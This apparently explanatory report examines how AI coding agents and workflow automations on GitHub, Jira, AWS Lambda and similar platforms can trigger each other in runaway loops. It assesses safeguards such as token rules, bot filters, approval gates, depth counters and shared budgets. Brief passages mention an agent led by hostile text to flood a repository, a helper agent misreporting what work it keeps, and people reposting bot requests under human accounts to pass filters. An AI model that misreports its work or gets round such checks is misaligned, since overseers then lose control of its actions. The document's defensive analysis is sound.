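Ignoring a holiday notice does almost no harm, because nobody needs to answer it. But the gift-card ticket in the coupon shop is a request for work. If the coding agent ignored every ticket from another agent, the gift-card field would stay broken. Agent platforms therefore need exceptions to any rule that agents ignore each other's output, and a loop can run through any of those exceptions.

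### GitHub's rule for its built-in token

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running workflows, which are series of automated steps that start when a certain event occurs. To change anything in the repository, a workflow needs a token, a credential that shows what it may do. GitHub creates a built-in token for each job in a workflow, and the token expires when the job ends. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* describes what happens when a workflow uses it:

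1. An event, such as a new issue, starts a workflow.
2. The workflow uses the built-in token to change something, for instance to add a label.
3. GitHub adds the label but does not start any workflow that normally runs when a label is added.

The rule is meant to prevent accidental recursion. It is more reliable than the email field because GitHub can identify the token used to make the change, so nobody has to remember to mark anything.

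The two exceptions are what GitHub calls dispatch events, which a workflow can always use to start another one explicitly. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but two workflows that dispatch each other can still form a loop.

The other exception is for pull requests. If a workflow uses the built-in token to open, reopen or add commits to a pull request, GitHub creates the usual runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them. Other changes, such as labelling or closing the pull request, still start no runs. GitHub introduced this exception on June 11, 2026. Before then, the rule against loops kept these pull requests from starting any runs, so people could accidentally merge them without tests, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026).

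GitHub illustrates the rule with two nearly identical workflows. Both add the label "triage" when somebody opens an issue. One uses the built-in token, so adding the label starts no other workflow. The other uses a personal access token, which a user creates and stores in the repository's settings, so adding the label starts every workflow that runs on new labels. A token from a GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub under its own identity, has the same effect as a personal access token.

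Suppose the shop uses the labelling workflow and adds a second one, in which an agent looks for related problems.

1. A new issue starts the labelling workflow, which adds "triage".
2. The label starts the agent, which finds a related problem and files an issue about it.
3. The new issue starts the labelling workflow again.

If both workflows use personal tokens, this continues for as long as the agent finds related problems. With ordinary events like these, a built-in token in either workflow stops the loop at that point. But an engineer who replaces that token for an unrelated reason can complete the loop, even if the workflows have run harmlessly for months.

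The rule also does nothing about agents that look for work themselves, such as Symphony and Discussion Task Miner, which can find what another agent wrote without needing an event. It therefore prevents only loops that depend on events, although GitHub describes it as "preventing infinite loops" in its documentation for agent workflows.

### Why teams restore the connection

Teams often replace the built-in token because they want their tests to run. The troubleshooting section of Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the documentation for running Claude in GitHub workflows, recommends this when tests don't run on Claude's commits. The team can either remove the built-in token, so that Claude acts through its own GitHub App, or supply another app's token. Claude's commits will then start the tests, but they will also start any other workflow that runs on new commits.

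GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes a narrower solution for agent workflows. The team can supply a second token, used only to add an empty commit to the agent's pull request, which starts the tests. The agent's issues and comments can still use the built-in token, so they don't start any workflows.

Teams also connect workflows because one agent needs the results of another. SSW, an Australian software consultancy, gives an example in a guide to GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the software behind Peli's Agent Factory. Suppose an agent has to file issues about outdated documentation and then open pull requests that link to them. It can't do both in one run because the issues don't exist until GitHub creates them at the end of the workflow.

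SSW recommends splitting the job into two workflows. In its example, the first workflow may file up to 30 issues with a shared label. It then starts the second workflow by name and passes it the label, which identifies the issues to work on. This relies on the exception for dispatch events and doesn't require a personal token to get around the rule.

Explicit dispatch is probably the better choice for most chains. An engineer can see the connection by reading the first workflow, whereas a personal token connects that workflow to every workflow that responds to new issues, including any that colleagues add later. Explicit dispatch can still create a loop, because GitHub would allow the second workflow to end by dispatching the first to look for more outdated pages.

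### Jira's setting and its loop detector

Jira has a similar restriction, but it depends on what made the change rather than on a token. In an example from Atlassian's *Jira automation rules don't execute because trigger is a different rule*, one automation rule sets a ticket's priority when its due date changes, and another chooses an assignee when the priority changes. By default, the second rule runs when a person changes the priority but not when the first rule does. Ticking "Allow rule trigger" in the second rule's settings lets it run in both cases.

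People have good reasons to tick the box. *Automation concepts*, an article on Atlassian's community forum, mentions the common case where a change to a parent ticket should also update the tickets below it.

Once the box is ticked, Jira relies on a loop detector. According to Atlassian's *Automation service limits*, the cloud version lets rules trigger themselves or each other ten times in quick succession, then stops them and records a "LOOP". Administrators can change the limit in Data Center, the version that companies host themselves.

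Jira's loop detector measures a chain's length without checking whether anything repeats, so it can stop legitimate work. Ly (2023), in *How are the loop are detected in Jira Automation?*, described a form that set off up to 26 different rules. None of them repeated, but Jira treated the chain as a loop. Atlassian's *Intermittent loop status in Automation* describes a false alarm from a single rule that creates ten tickets and copies attachments to them. Jira sometimes stops the rule at the tenth ticket.

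Jira's safeguards can also miss loops. *Automation concepts* discusses a reported bug in which the form-submission trigger responds to other rules even when the box is not ticked. Another bug report, Atlassian's *Assets Automation*, describes a rule that updates an object whenever somebody updates that object. With the box ticked, the rule's own update can set it off again. According to the report, Jira should detect the loop after one or two updates, but the rule can keep running.

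These are individual reports, so they don't show how often the safeguards fail. But Atlassian's standard procedure for a runaway rule is to disable it immediately and ask for a credit for the accidental runs, which suggests that the detector doesn't catch every loop before it runs up a cost.

Agents may make such loops harder to detect. Suppose a Jira rule starts an outside agent, which works for 20 minutes and then edits the ticket through its own account. Jira may treat this as an ordinary user edit, which would start other rules even without the box ticked. The 20-minute gap could also keep the chain from counting as "quick succession". A team that connects agents to Jira should test this before relying on either safeguard.

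### How coding agents treat bots

The makers of coding agents have added checks at the other end of the connection. Before the agent starts, a program checks which account caused the event. The defaults differ:

| Integration | What it ignores by default | How a team can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code GitHub Action | Bot accounts, and people without write access | List the permitted accounts |
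| Codex GitHub Action | Accounts without write access, including bots | List permitted users, or exempt bots from the check |
| Cursor automations | Comments by bots on pull requests | Repost the comment from a person's account |
| Copilot automations | Events from users without write access | Allow these events |

Anthropic says its default is meant to prevent loops. The check for Codex in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* is mainly for security, and the separate exemption for bots is off by default. Cursor's default appears in *Automations*, a thread on the company's forum, and a reply there attributes it to security concerns, including chained triggers.

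The user who started that thread reasonably wanted an agent that would respond when a review bot such as CodeRabbit commented on a pull request. The reply suggested a helper program that detects the bot's comment and posts a request to Cursor through a real user's account. This works, but it makes an automatic request look like a human one to every other filter in the repository. Anthropic's list of permitted bots is safer because the bot keeps its own name.

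A filter can also treat an agent's output as a person's when nobody has tried to bypass it. According to Cursor's *Automations*, an automation that runs on a user's behalf opens pull requests under that user's GitHub account, though its comments appear under Cursor's name. If the same repository runs Claude on every new pull request, Anthropic's check for bots would probably let these pull requests through. A team can avoid this by giving the automation a service account, so that its pull requests appear under Cursor's name too.

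GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has become easier for other software to start. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that Copilot would change its pull requests only when someone with write access mentioned it by name in a comment. GitHub has since added automations, which can start Copilot on a schedule or when a new issue, pull request or commit appears, without a person requesting each task (*About Copilot automations*). Since August 3, 2026, a comment containing a chosen phrase has also been able to start an automation. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) suggests uses such as creating follow-up issues for refactoring. Later that month, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's code review could automatically review pull requests by bots and give Copilot's own pull requests a full review.

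GitHub acknowledges in its guidance on Copilot's risks that an issue or pull request from one automation could trigger another. Ignoring users without write access doesn't prevent this, because GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation, who must have write access. As a safeguard, GitHub mentions that GitHub Actions workflows don't run on a pull request until a person approves them. But Copilot automations are separate from those workflows, so if one automation files an issue and another starts on new issues, the work can continue without reaching that approval.

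Such loops are also hard to check for in advance. According to GitHub, automations are private to their creators, and even the repository's administrators can't see them. Two engineers could each create a harmless automation without knowing that the two automations form a loop. Other people can see the resulting sessions and their logs, so they could find evidence of a loop once it was running. The automations' creators pay the charges, so they at least would have a reason to look.

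### Approval before the next agent starts

A platform can also hold a new task until a person approves it, which keeps useful suggestions that a filter would discard. The blog Cranking out Good Code describes a way to do this with text files. An agent plans a project as a folder of tasks, the blogger reviews the plan, and the agent works until the folder is empty. The agent puts any further ideas in a separate folder called "proposed", which the blogger looks at every 30 to 60 minutes.

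"Until it's empty" works as a stopping rule because the agent's ideas go into a separate folder. If they went into the main folder, it might never be empty. The blog reports that the method produced 50,000 lines of code in two weeks and a folder full of good ideas, but not how many of those ideas the author accepted. The gate also depends on the agent putting its ideas in the right folder, just as agents under the workflow file in *opensymphony 1.3.3* have to remember to use the backlog.

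If an agent has no write access, software can block its changes until they pass a check. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent can read the repository but can only request changes. After the agent exits, ordinary software checks the type, number and content of the requested changes, according to GitHub's *Under the hood*. One danger it describes is that an agent could read hostile text and then flood a repository with pointless issues and pull requests.

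A team could use the same design to give every agent-filed issue a "proposed" label that the agent can't leave off. GitHub already does something similar with pull requests, since an agent can't override a workflow setting that makes them drafts. Teams can also require a person's approval before one workflow starts another.

Requiring approval before an agent is assigned wastes the least work, because the agent hasn't started. Some of GitHub's checks come later. Copilot can't approve or merge its own pull requests, and approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count toward the repository's required approvals, so somebody else has to agree. These checks protect the code well, but they apply only after the agent has written it.

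GitHub describes the approval it introduced in June 2026 as a security measure, because a workflow may have access to sensitive information. A reviewer can correctly decide that the code is safe to run without considering whether anyone needed it.

A platform can also limit the number of open pull requests. If the shop's agents may have ten open at once and people close five a day, the agents can open at most five a day on average, however many tickets are waiting. This keeps the agents from outpacing the reviewers, though it doesn't shorten the list of tickets.

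GitHub's workflow settings can produce a similar limit. By default, a workflow may open one pull request per run, and teams can have pull requests close automatically after a certain period so that ones nobody looks at don't stay open indefinitely. A workflow that runs once a day with a 14-day expiry would have about 14 open at most. However, by default, when GitHub can't create the pull request, for example because the organisation's settings forbid it, it files an issue instead. If another agent takes its tasks from the issue list, the blocked change becomes a new task for that agent.

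### Does approval cost too much attention?

An approval gate for every follow-up ticket seems to bring back the shortage of human attention that OpenAI built Symphony to solve.

However, reading a ticket takes much less attention than supervising an agent or reviewing its code. Suppose a product manager needs one minute to decide on a ticket, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to review the resulting pull request. With 30 tickets, the gate takes 30 minutes and saves 15 for every ticket the product manager rejects. It saves time overall if she rejects more than two, even without counting further tickets the rejected ones might have led to. If nobody reviews the pull requests, though, the gate uses more human time than it saves, and the shop has to justify it by lower spending on agents or a better product.

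The shop could make fewer decisions by approving some kinds of ticket in advance. For example, it could let agents start on any bug that a failing test confirms and hold only suggested improvements for approval. OpenAI's engineers also save time by approving a plan once, before the agent turns it into many tickets. This works when the engineers can foresee the whole job, but it can't cover problems that agents discover later.

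Removing people from the work may also make them less selective. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* reports OpenAI's view that each code change seems to take less effort once engineers no longer supervise the sessions. This makes speculative ideas easier to try, but it also gives people less reason to reject a mediocre ticket. A slightly higher approval rate can be enough to push the mean offspring above 1, even if none of the product manager's decisions looks careless.

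She might also start approving tickets out of habit, though the evidence for this is indirect. In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators skip the approval that workflows normally need after Copilot changes a pull request. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says the reason is that waiting for approval slows feedback on Copilot's work. This suggests that some teams find the approval step a nuisance, but not that people who keep it approve without reading. Approvals without a comment, which He and colleagues found to be common, could mean that people barely looked or that they found nothing wrong.

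A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the agents may have started filing better tickets. The shop could find out by occasionally adding a few clearly pointless tickets and counting how many the product manager approves. She should know about this practice, and someone must remove the approved ones before an agent starts work on them.

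## Which limits guarantee that the work ends?

A process must end if every step lowers a whole number that cannot fall below zero. If the number starts at 20, there can be at most 20 steps, whatever people and models decide. Programmers use this principle to prove that a loop in ordinary code will finish. An approval gate doesn't provide the same guarantee, because it holds back a loop only while people keep rejecting enough tasks.

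A team can give each task a number and require every new task to have a lower number than its parent. No line of descent can then continue forever, but the total number of tasks may be huge if tasks have many children. Alternatively, the team can keep one count for the whole chain, starting at 30, for example, and subtract one whenever any agent creates a task. This caps the total directly, but the agents need a shared place to keep the count.

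Either way, software has to lower the number on every path around the loop, and nothing may raise it again. Each run also needs its own time limit, or the chain could hang on a single task. Many of the safeguards that platforms offer don't meet one of these requirements.

### Counts that travel with the work

Computer networks have long used a limit of this kind. Every packet of data on the internet carries a count of how many more routers may forward it. Each router lowers the count by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero, so two misconfigured routers cannot pass a packet back and forth forever.

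Amazon Web Services (AWS) counts upward instead in Lambda, its service for running short programs, called functions, in response to events. In *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande describe a function that should take orders from one queue and write them to another. By mistake, it writes them back to the first queue, and each order starts the function again. AWS attaches a count to the event and raises it whenever the function sends the event on. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda currently stops the chain after about 16 runs of the function. Here, the whole number that falls is the number of runs left before the limit.

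Nobody has to judge whether the orders are worth processing, but the count continues only while it passes through software that supports it. Lambda doesn't detect loops that run through DynamoDB, an AWS database. It also misses loops in functions that use an old version of AWS's programming library. Similarly, an agent that reads one ticket in an issue tracker and writes another will lose the count unless somebody has built a field for it.

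A limit of 16 steps can also allow far more than 16 runs. If the function wrote two orders back to the queue on each run, both orders would carry the step count, and the function could run 65,535 times before every branch reached the limit.

GitHub and Jira limit the depth of some chains too. When workflows are set to start as others finish, GitHub allows three levels after the first. In the example in GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, six workflows, A to F, are set to run one after another, but E and F never start. Jira uses its depth limit to detect loops. Levy (2024) received an error message that gave the chain's length as ten and included advice to check all the rules, so the administrator had to find the link at fault.

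### Why one successor per run is not enough

GitHub's software for agent workflows has many default limits. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* covers what an agent may create, and its draft *AI Credits Specification* (2026) covers spending on models.

| What GitHub limits | Default | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning an agent to a task | 1 | Each run |
| Starting another workflow | 1 (teams can allow up to 50) | Each run |
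| Opening a new agent session | 1 (teams can allow up to 10) | Each run |
| Creating issues | 1 | Each run |
| The agent's working time | 20 minutes | Each run |
| Spending on models | $10 | Each run |
| Spending on models | $50 | Each workflow, over 24 hours |

Limiting each run to one new task keeps tasks from multiplying, but it doesn't end a chain, because no counter decreases from one run to the next. GitHub rejects a workflow set up to start itself, but two workflows can still start each other.

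GitHub also waits ten seconds between assigning one agent and the next, and five seconds between starting one workflow and the next. Teams cannot switch these delays off. The delays apply only between operations in the same run, so they never take effect under the default cap of one.

Teams can also set an expiry time, after which GitHub will not start the workflow's agent. If the expiry is a fixed date, any loop that needs this workflow must end by then, whatever the agents do. GitHub's example uses "+48h", which it describes as 48 hours from the trigger. If each run's own trigger starts the clock, every run in the chain gets another 48 hours and the expiry never stops the loop.

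The limits on GitHub Actions in general have similar gaps. Since April 2026, GitHub has allowed at most 50 reruns of a workflow run. GitHub's *Actions workflows are limited to 50 reruns* (2026) explains that some automations had attempted hundreds of retries. The limit ends the retries of one run, but a new run gets its own 50. GitHub also accepts at most 500 new runs every ten seconds. This protects GitHub's servers, but it would allow more than four million runs a day, which is too many to protect a customer's budget.

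Each of these limits, such as the limit of ten review rounds in CleverAgents, applies to a step inside the loop, but the loop can still continue along a path that the limit doesn't cover.

### Budgets that agents share, and budgets that refill

A budget guarantees that the work ends if every model call costs at least some minimum amount and all the agents in the chain draw on the same sum. Software can safely copy a depth limit to every new task, as long as it lowers the number each time, but the agents have to share or divide a budget. If a task with a budget of $10 passes the full amount to each of three new tasks, those three can spend $30 in total, and if each of them does the same, the next nine can spend $90.

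Microsoft's TokenOps tracks the total in a shared ledger. By default, it checks a local copy of the total before each call and updates the ledger afterwards, so several agents that call a model at the same moment can exceed the cap. A stricter setting reads the ledger before every call, which takes slightly longer. TokenOps can also calculate the most that the next call could use and refuse the call if the remaining budget wouldn't cover it. Even with some overshoot, the cap still guarantees that the work ends, because further calls stop once the total reaches it.

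A budget that refills limits the rate of work but doesn't guarantee that the work ends. An endless chain could stay within GitHub's $50 a day and cost about $18,000 a year. Most Jira plans cap the number of rule runs per month. When a company reaches the cap, all the rules for that product stop, including the useful ones. Atlassian notes that they resume automatically on the first of the next month, so the loop can resume too unless somebody has disabled the faulty rule.

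GitHub also skips the daily budget check for runs that start in certain ways, including through a "repository dispatch", which a workflow can use to start work in another repository. GitHub's reasoning is that the workflow that started the run is responsible for its own daily budget. If two workflows start each other this way, GitHub checks neither one's daily budget. Each run is still limited to $10, but each new run gets another $10.

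GitHub's *Cost Management* describes a report that groups linked runs into an "episode" and adds up their usage. A cap on an episode's total would limit the whole chain, but the two default budgets cover only a single run and a single workflow's usage in a day.

### Running out of different tasks

A duplicate check can guarantee that the work ends only if the number of different possible tasks is limited. Suppose the coupon shop lets its agents file one ticket for each of its 400 source files and rejects a second ticket for the same file. The agents can then file at most 400 tickets. If the check compares titles instead, and agents can write any title, they can always file another ticket.

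GitHub's optional check compares the title of a new issue with those of open and recently closed ones. A team can set it to block only exact matches, or also titles that differ by up to a chosen number of characters. The check would allow both "Accept coupon codes with stray spaces" and "Ignore spaces around coupon codes", although they describe the same task. But if the team tolerates one changed character, the check would block "Fix checkout test 4" when an issue called "Fix checkout test 3" already exists.

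Blocking a real duplicate can be a mistake too. When the shop's agents undo their own fix for the coupon codes, the original fault returns, so a new ticket is justified. Rejecting that ticket would end the cycle but leave customers unable to use their coupons.

Atlassian suggests a different check for Jira rules that keep triggering themselves. The rule adds a label such as "automation-processed" to each ticket it handles and skips tickets that already have it. This works for a fixed set of tickets because the number of unlabeled tickets falls each time the rule handles one. But new tickets don't have the label, so the check does not stop a rule that creates tickets.

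### Can a helper promise to keep some of the work?

Chains of pure delegation, in which each agent passes on its whole task, seem to allow a more elegant solution. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) propose one as part of Lossless Context Management, a memory-management system they built into a coding agent called Volt. When a helper agent wants to delegate to another helper, it must fill in two fields, one describing the work it is handing on and the other describing the work it will still do itself. If it cannot name anything it is keeping, the software rejects the request and tells it to do the work directly.

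Ehrlich and Blackman argue that this forces each helper to have less responsibility than the one before, so the chain must eventually reach an agent that does the work. They conclude that the system needs no fixed depth limit and report no runaway delegation in their evaluation.

The rule probably prevents many careless hand-offs, because a model that has to name its own share of the work may detect that it has none. But the claim of a guarantee is too strong, because the paper describes no check that the helper's account is true. A helper could say it is keeping the database work and then hand that on too.

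Even an honest helper could continue the chain. Suppose it receives "Make the checkout reliable", delegates all the repairs, and keeps "Check the final result", which is real work. If every later helper also keeps a final check of its own and delegates the repairs, nobody repairs the checkout.

Making each delegated task strictly smaller does not guarantee that the work ends either. If each helper does half of its task and delegates the rest, the remaining share falls to a half, a quarter, then an eighth, but never reaches zero. The guarantee holds only if task size is a whole number, or at least if there is a smallest possible piece. An agent converting 64 files reaches single files after six halvings, but a task like "improve reliability" has no smallest piece.

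The rule also does not apply to the main agent, or to a helper that splits its work among several parallel helpers. Ehrlich and Blackman reason that parallel tasks don't form a nested chain. That is true of a single split, but if the new helpers can split their work again, the tasks form a growing tree. Another of their tools explicitly allows such nesting. They report no endless recursion with it, and suggest this is because each level works on a smaller unit. Their evaluation provides little evidence about delegation, because it consisted of questions about long texts, and Volt relied on a tool that sends each item to a model that cannot delegate.

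A version that software can check would come closer to a guarantee. If the helper receives a list of 64 files and can pass on only a shorter list drawn from it, there can be at most 63 further delegations in a row. The same paper uses this kind of measure when it shortens an agent's memory. If a model's summary is no shorter than the original, the software prompts for a terser one. If that fails too, it cuts the text to 512 tokens without using a model. Software counts the tokens, so the check doesn't rely on the model's account of its own work.

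For a shared queue, the exemption for the main agent matters most. Each ticket in the coupon shop starts a new main agent, so a rule about helpers would not apply to the step from one ticket to the next.

### A depth field in the coupon shop

Suppose the shop's reviewing agent always finds one more improvement. The shop limits each run to 50 steps and $2, and each review may file only one ticket. Each ticket takes an hour and two $1.50 runs, one to write the change and one to review it. After a week, the agents have finished 168 tickets at a cost of $504, and the chain is still going even though no run has broken a limit.

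The shop now adds a field called "follow-ups left", which software sets to 3 on every request from a person. When an agent files a ticket, the software takes the number from the ticket the agent is working on, subtracts one and writes the result on the new ticket. If the current ticket is at zero, the suggestion goes to a list for the product manager instead.

| Ticket | Request | Filed by | Follow-ups left |
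|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept coupon codes with stray spaces | Employee | 3 |
| 2 | Fix the same flaw in the gift-card field | Reviewing agent | 2 |
| 3 | Add a test for the gift-card field | Reviewing agent | 1 |
| 4 | Rename the gift-card test | Reviewing agent | 0 |
| None | Tidy the test file | Reviewing agent | Goes to the product manager |

The chain ends after four tickets and $12, even though every run behaved as before. The field limits generations rather than tickets, so if each review could file three tickets, it would allow 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 tickets. If that is too many, a shop could also cap the tickets for each original request at, say, ten.

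The number has to carry over however work returns to the queue. The shop's monitoring agent files tickets about failed checkouts without knowing which fix caused the failures, so its tickets have no number. If the software treated them as new requests, the cycle over the old coupon codes would start again at 3 in every round. The safe choice is to hold any agent's ticket that has no number until a person approves it, although this delays some genuine alerts. A team that can't accept the delay could let the monitoring agent start a few repairs a day without approval, but that would only slow the loop.

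Agents must not be able to edit the field or file tickets through an employee's account, since either could restore the full allowance. Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether scheduled work counts as a new request. If an agent scans the code every night and each scan counts, every chain will end, but a new one can begin the next night.

### Useful work that the limits stop

A depth limit cannot distinguish a loop from a long job. *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, a discussion on AWS's help forum, describes a loop that a developer built on purpose and Lambda stopped at the 16th pass. One reply pointed out that customers can switch off loop detection. AWS (2026) mentioned the same option in August, when it extended the detection to all its commercial regions. But a function with detection switched off also loses this protection against accidental loops.

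Jira's limit is less flexible. Dhuppar (2022), in *Can I increase the Loop Detection sevice limit in JIRA automation*, described a rule that updated the dates of related subtasks but worked only when there were fewer than ten. An Atlassian employee replied that nobody could raise the limit and that reaching it was a sign the rule needed restructuring. That may be good advice, but the limit blocked a rule that was doing what its author wanted.

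When a limit blocks useful work, people may remove it. In June 2026, the AI code reviewer for Java.Interop, a library that connects .NET programs with Java, would no longer start because it had used 5,502 credits, or about $55, against GitHub's daily limit of 5,000. Java.Interop's *Disable daily AIC guardrail for PR reviewer workflow* (2026) turned off the daily limit and left only the budget for each run. Raising the daily limit would have let the reviewer run again while still capping its daily use.

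The right depth limit depends on how long useful chains are. Suppose again that each fix in the coupon shop has a 40% chance of leading to two new tickets, so every chain would end even without a limit. A limit of five generations of follow-ups would cut short only about 7% of requests, but it would remove 26% of all tasks because the few long chains contain so many of them. A limit of ten generations would remove about 9% of all tasks.

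The higher limit allows more tasks if something goes wrong. If the chance of two new tickets rises to 60%, a request creates about ten tasks on average under the limit of five, and about 32 under the limit of ten. In the worst case, where every fix leads to two tickets, the totals are 63 and 2,047. A team could start with the lower limit and raise it if the product manager keeps approving the suggestions that the limit holds back.

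Stopping in the middle can do more damage than not starting. Suppose an agent splits a change to the coupon database into three tickets: copy the codes to a new table, switch the checkout to that table, and delete the old one. If the budget runs out after the first ticket, the shop has two copies of its coupons, and they may soon differ. GitHub lets an agent make one operation wait for another to succeed, but it does not undo earlier operations if a later one fails.

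A limit can affect work that was not part of the loop. Lambda can process several messages from a queue as a batch, and it uses the highest count in the batch for all of them. If one message has gone around too often, Lambda drops the others too, according to Puthran and colleagues. The messages are not necessarily lost, because the queue can move them to a separate "dead-letter" queue after repeated failures. AWS warns customers not to connect such a queue to the function that failed, because this can create another loop. For the same reason, no agent should take tasks from the product manager's list in the coupon shop.

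An early warning can give an agent time to finish properly. At about 80% of the budget, Microsoft's system can switch to a cheaper model and tell the agent to answer from what it already has. It stops the run only as a last resort, because stopping a legitimate run causes the outage the control was meant to prevent. In 27 test runs, Microsoft's controls reduced the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. However, the test was small, and finishing within the cap doesn't mean the answer was right.

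A warning helps less when the remaining work can't be shortened, as with the coupon database. In that case, the software should reserve enough of the allowance for all three tickets before an agent starts the first.
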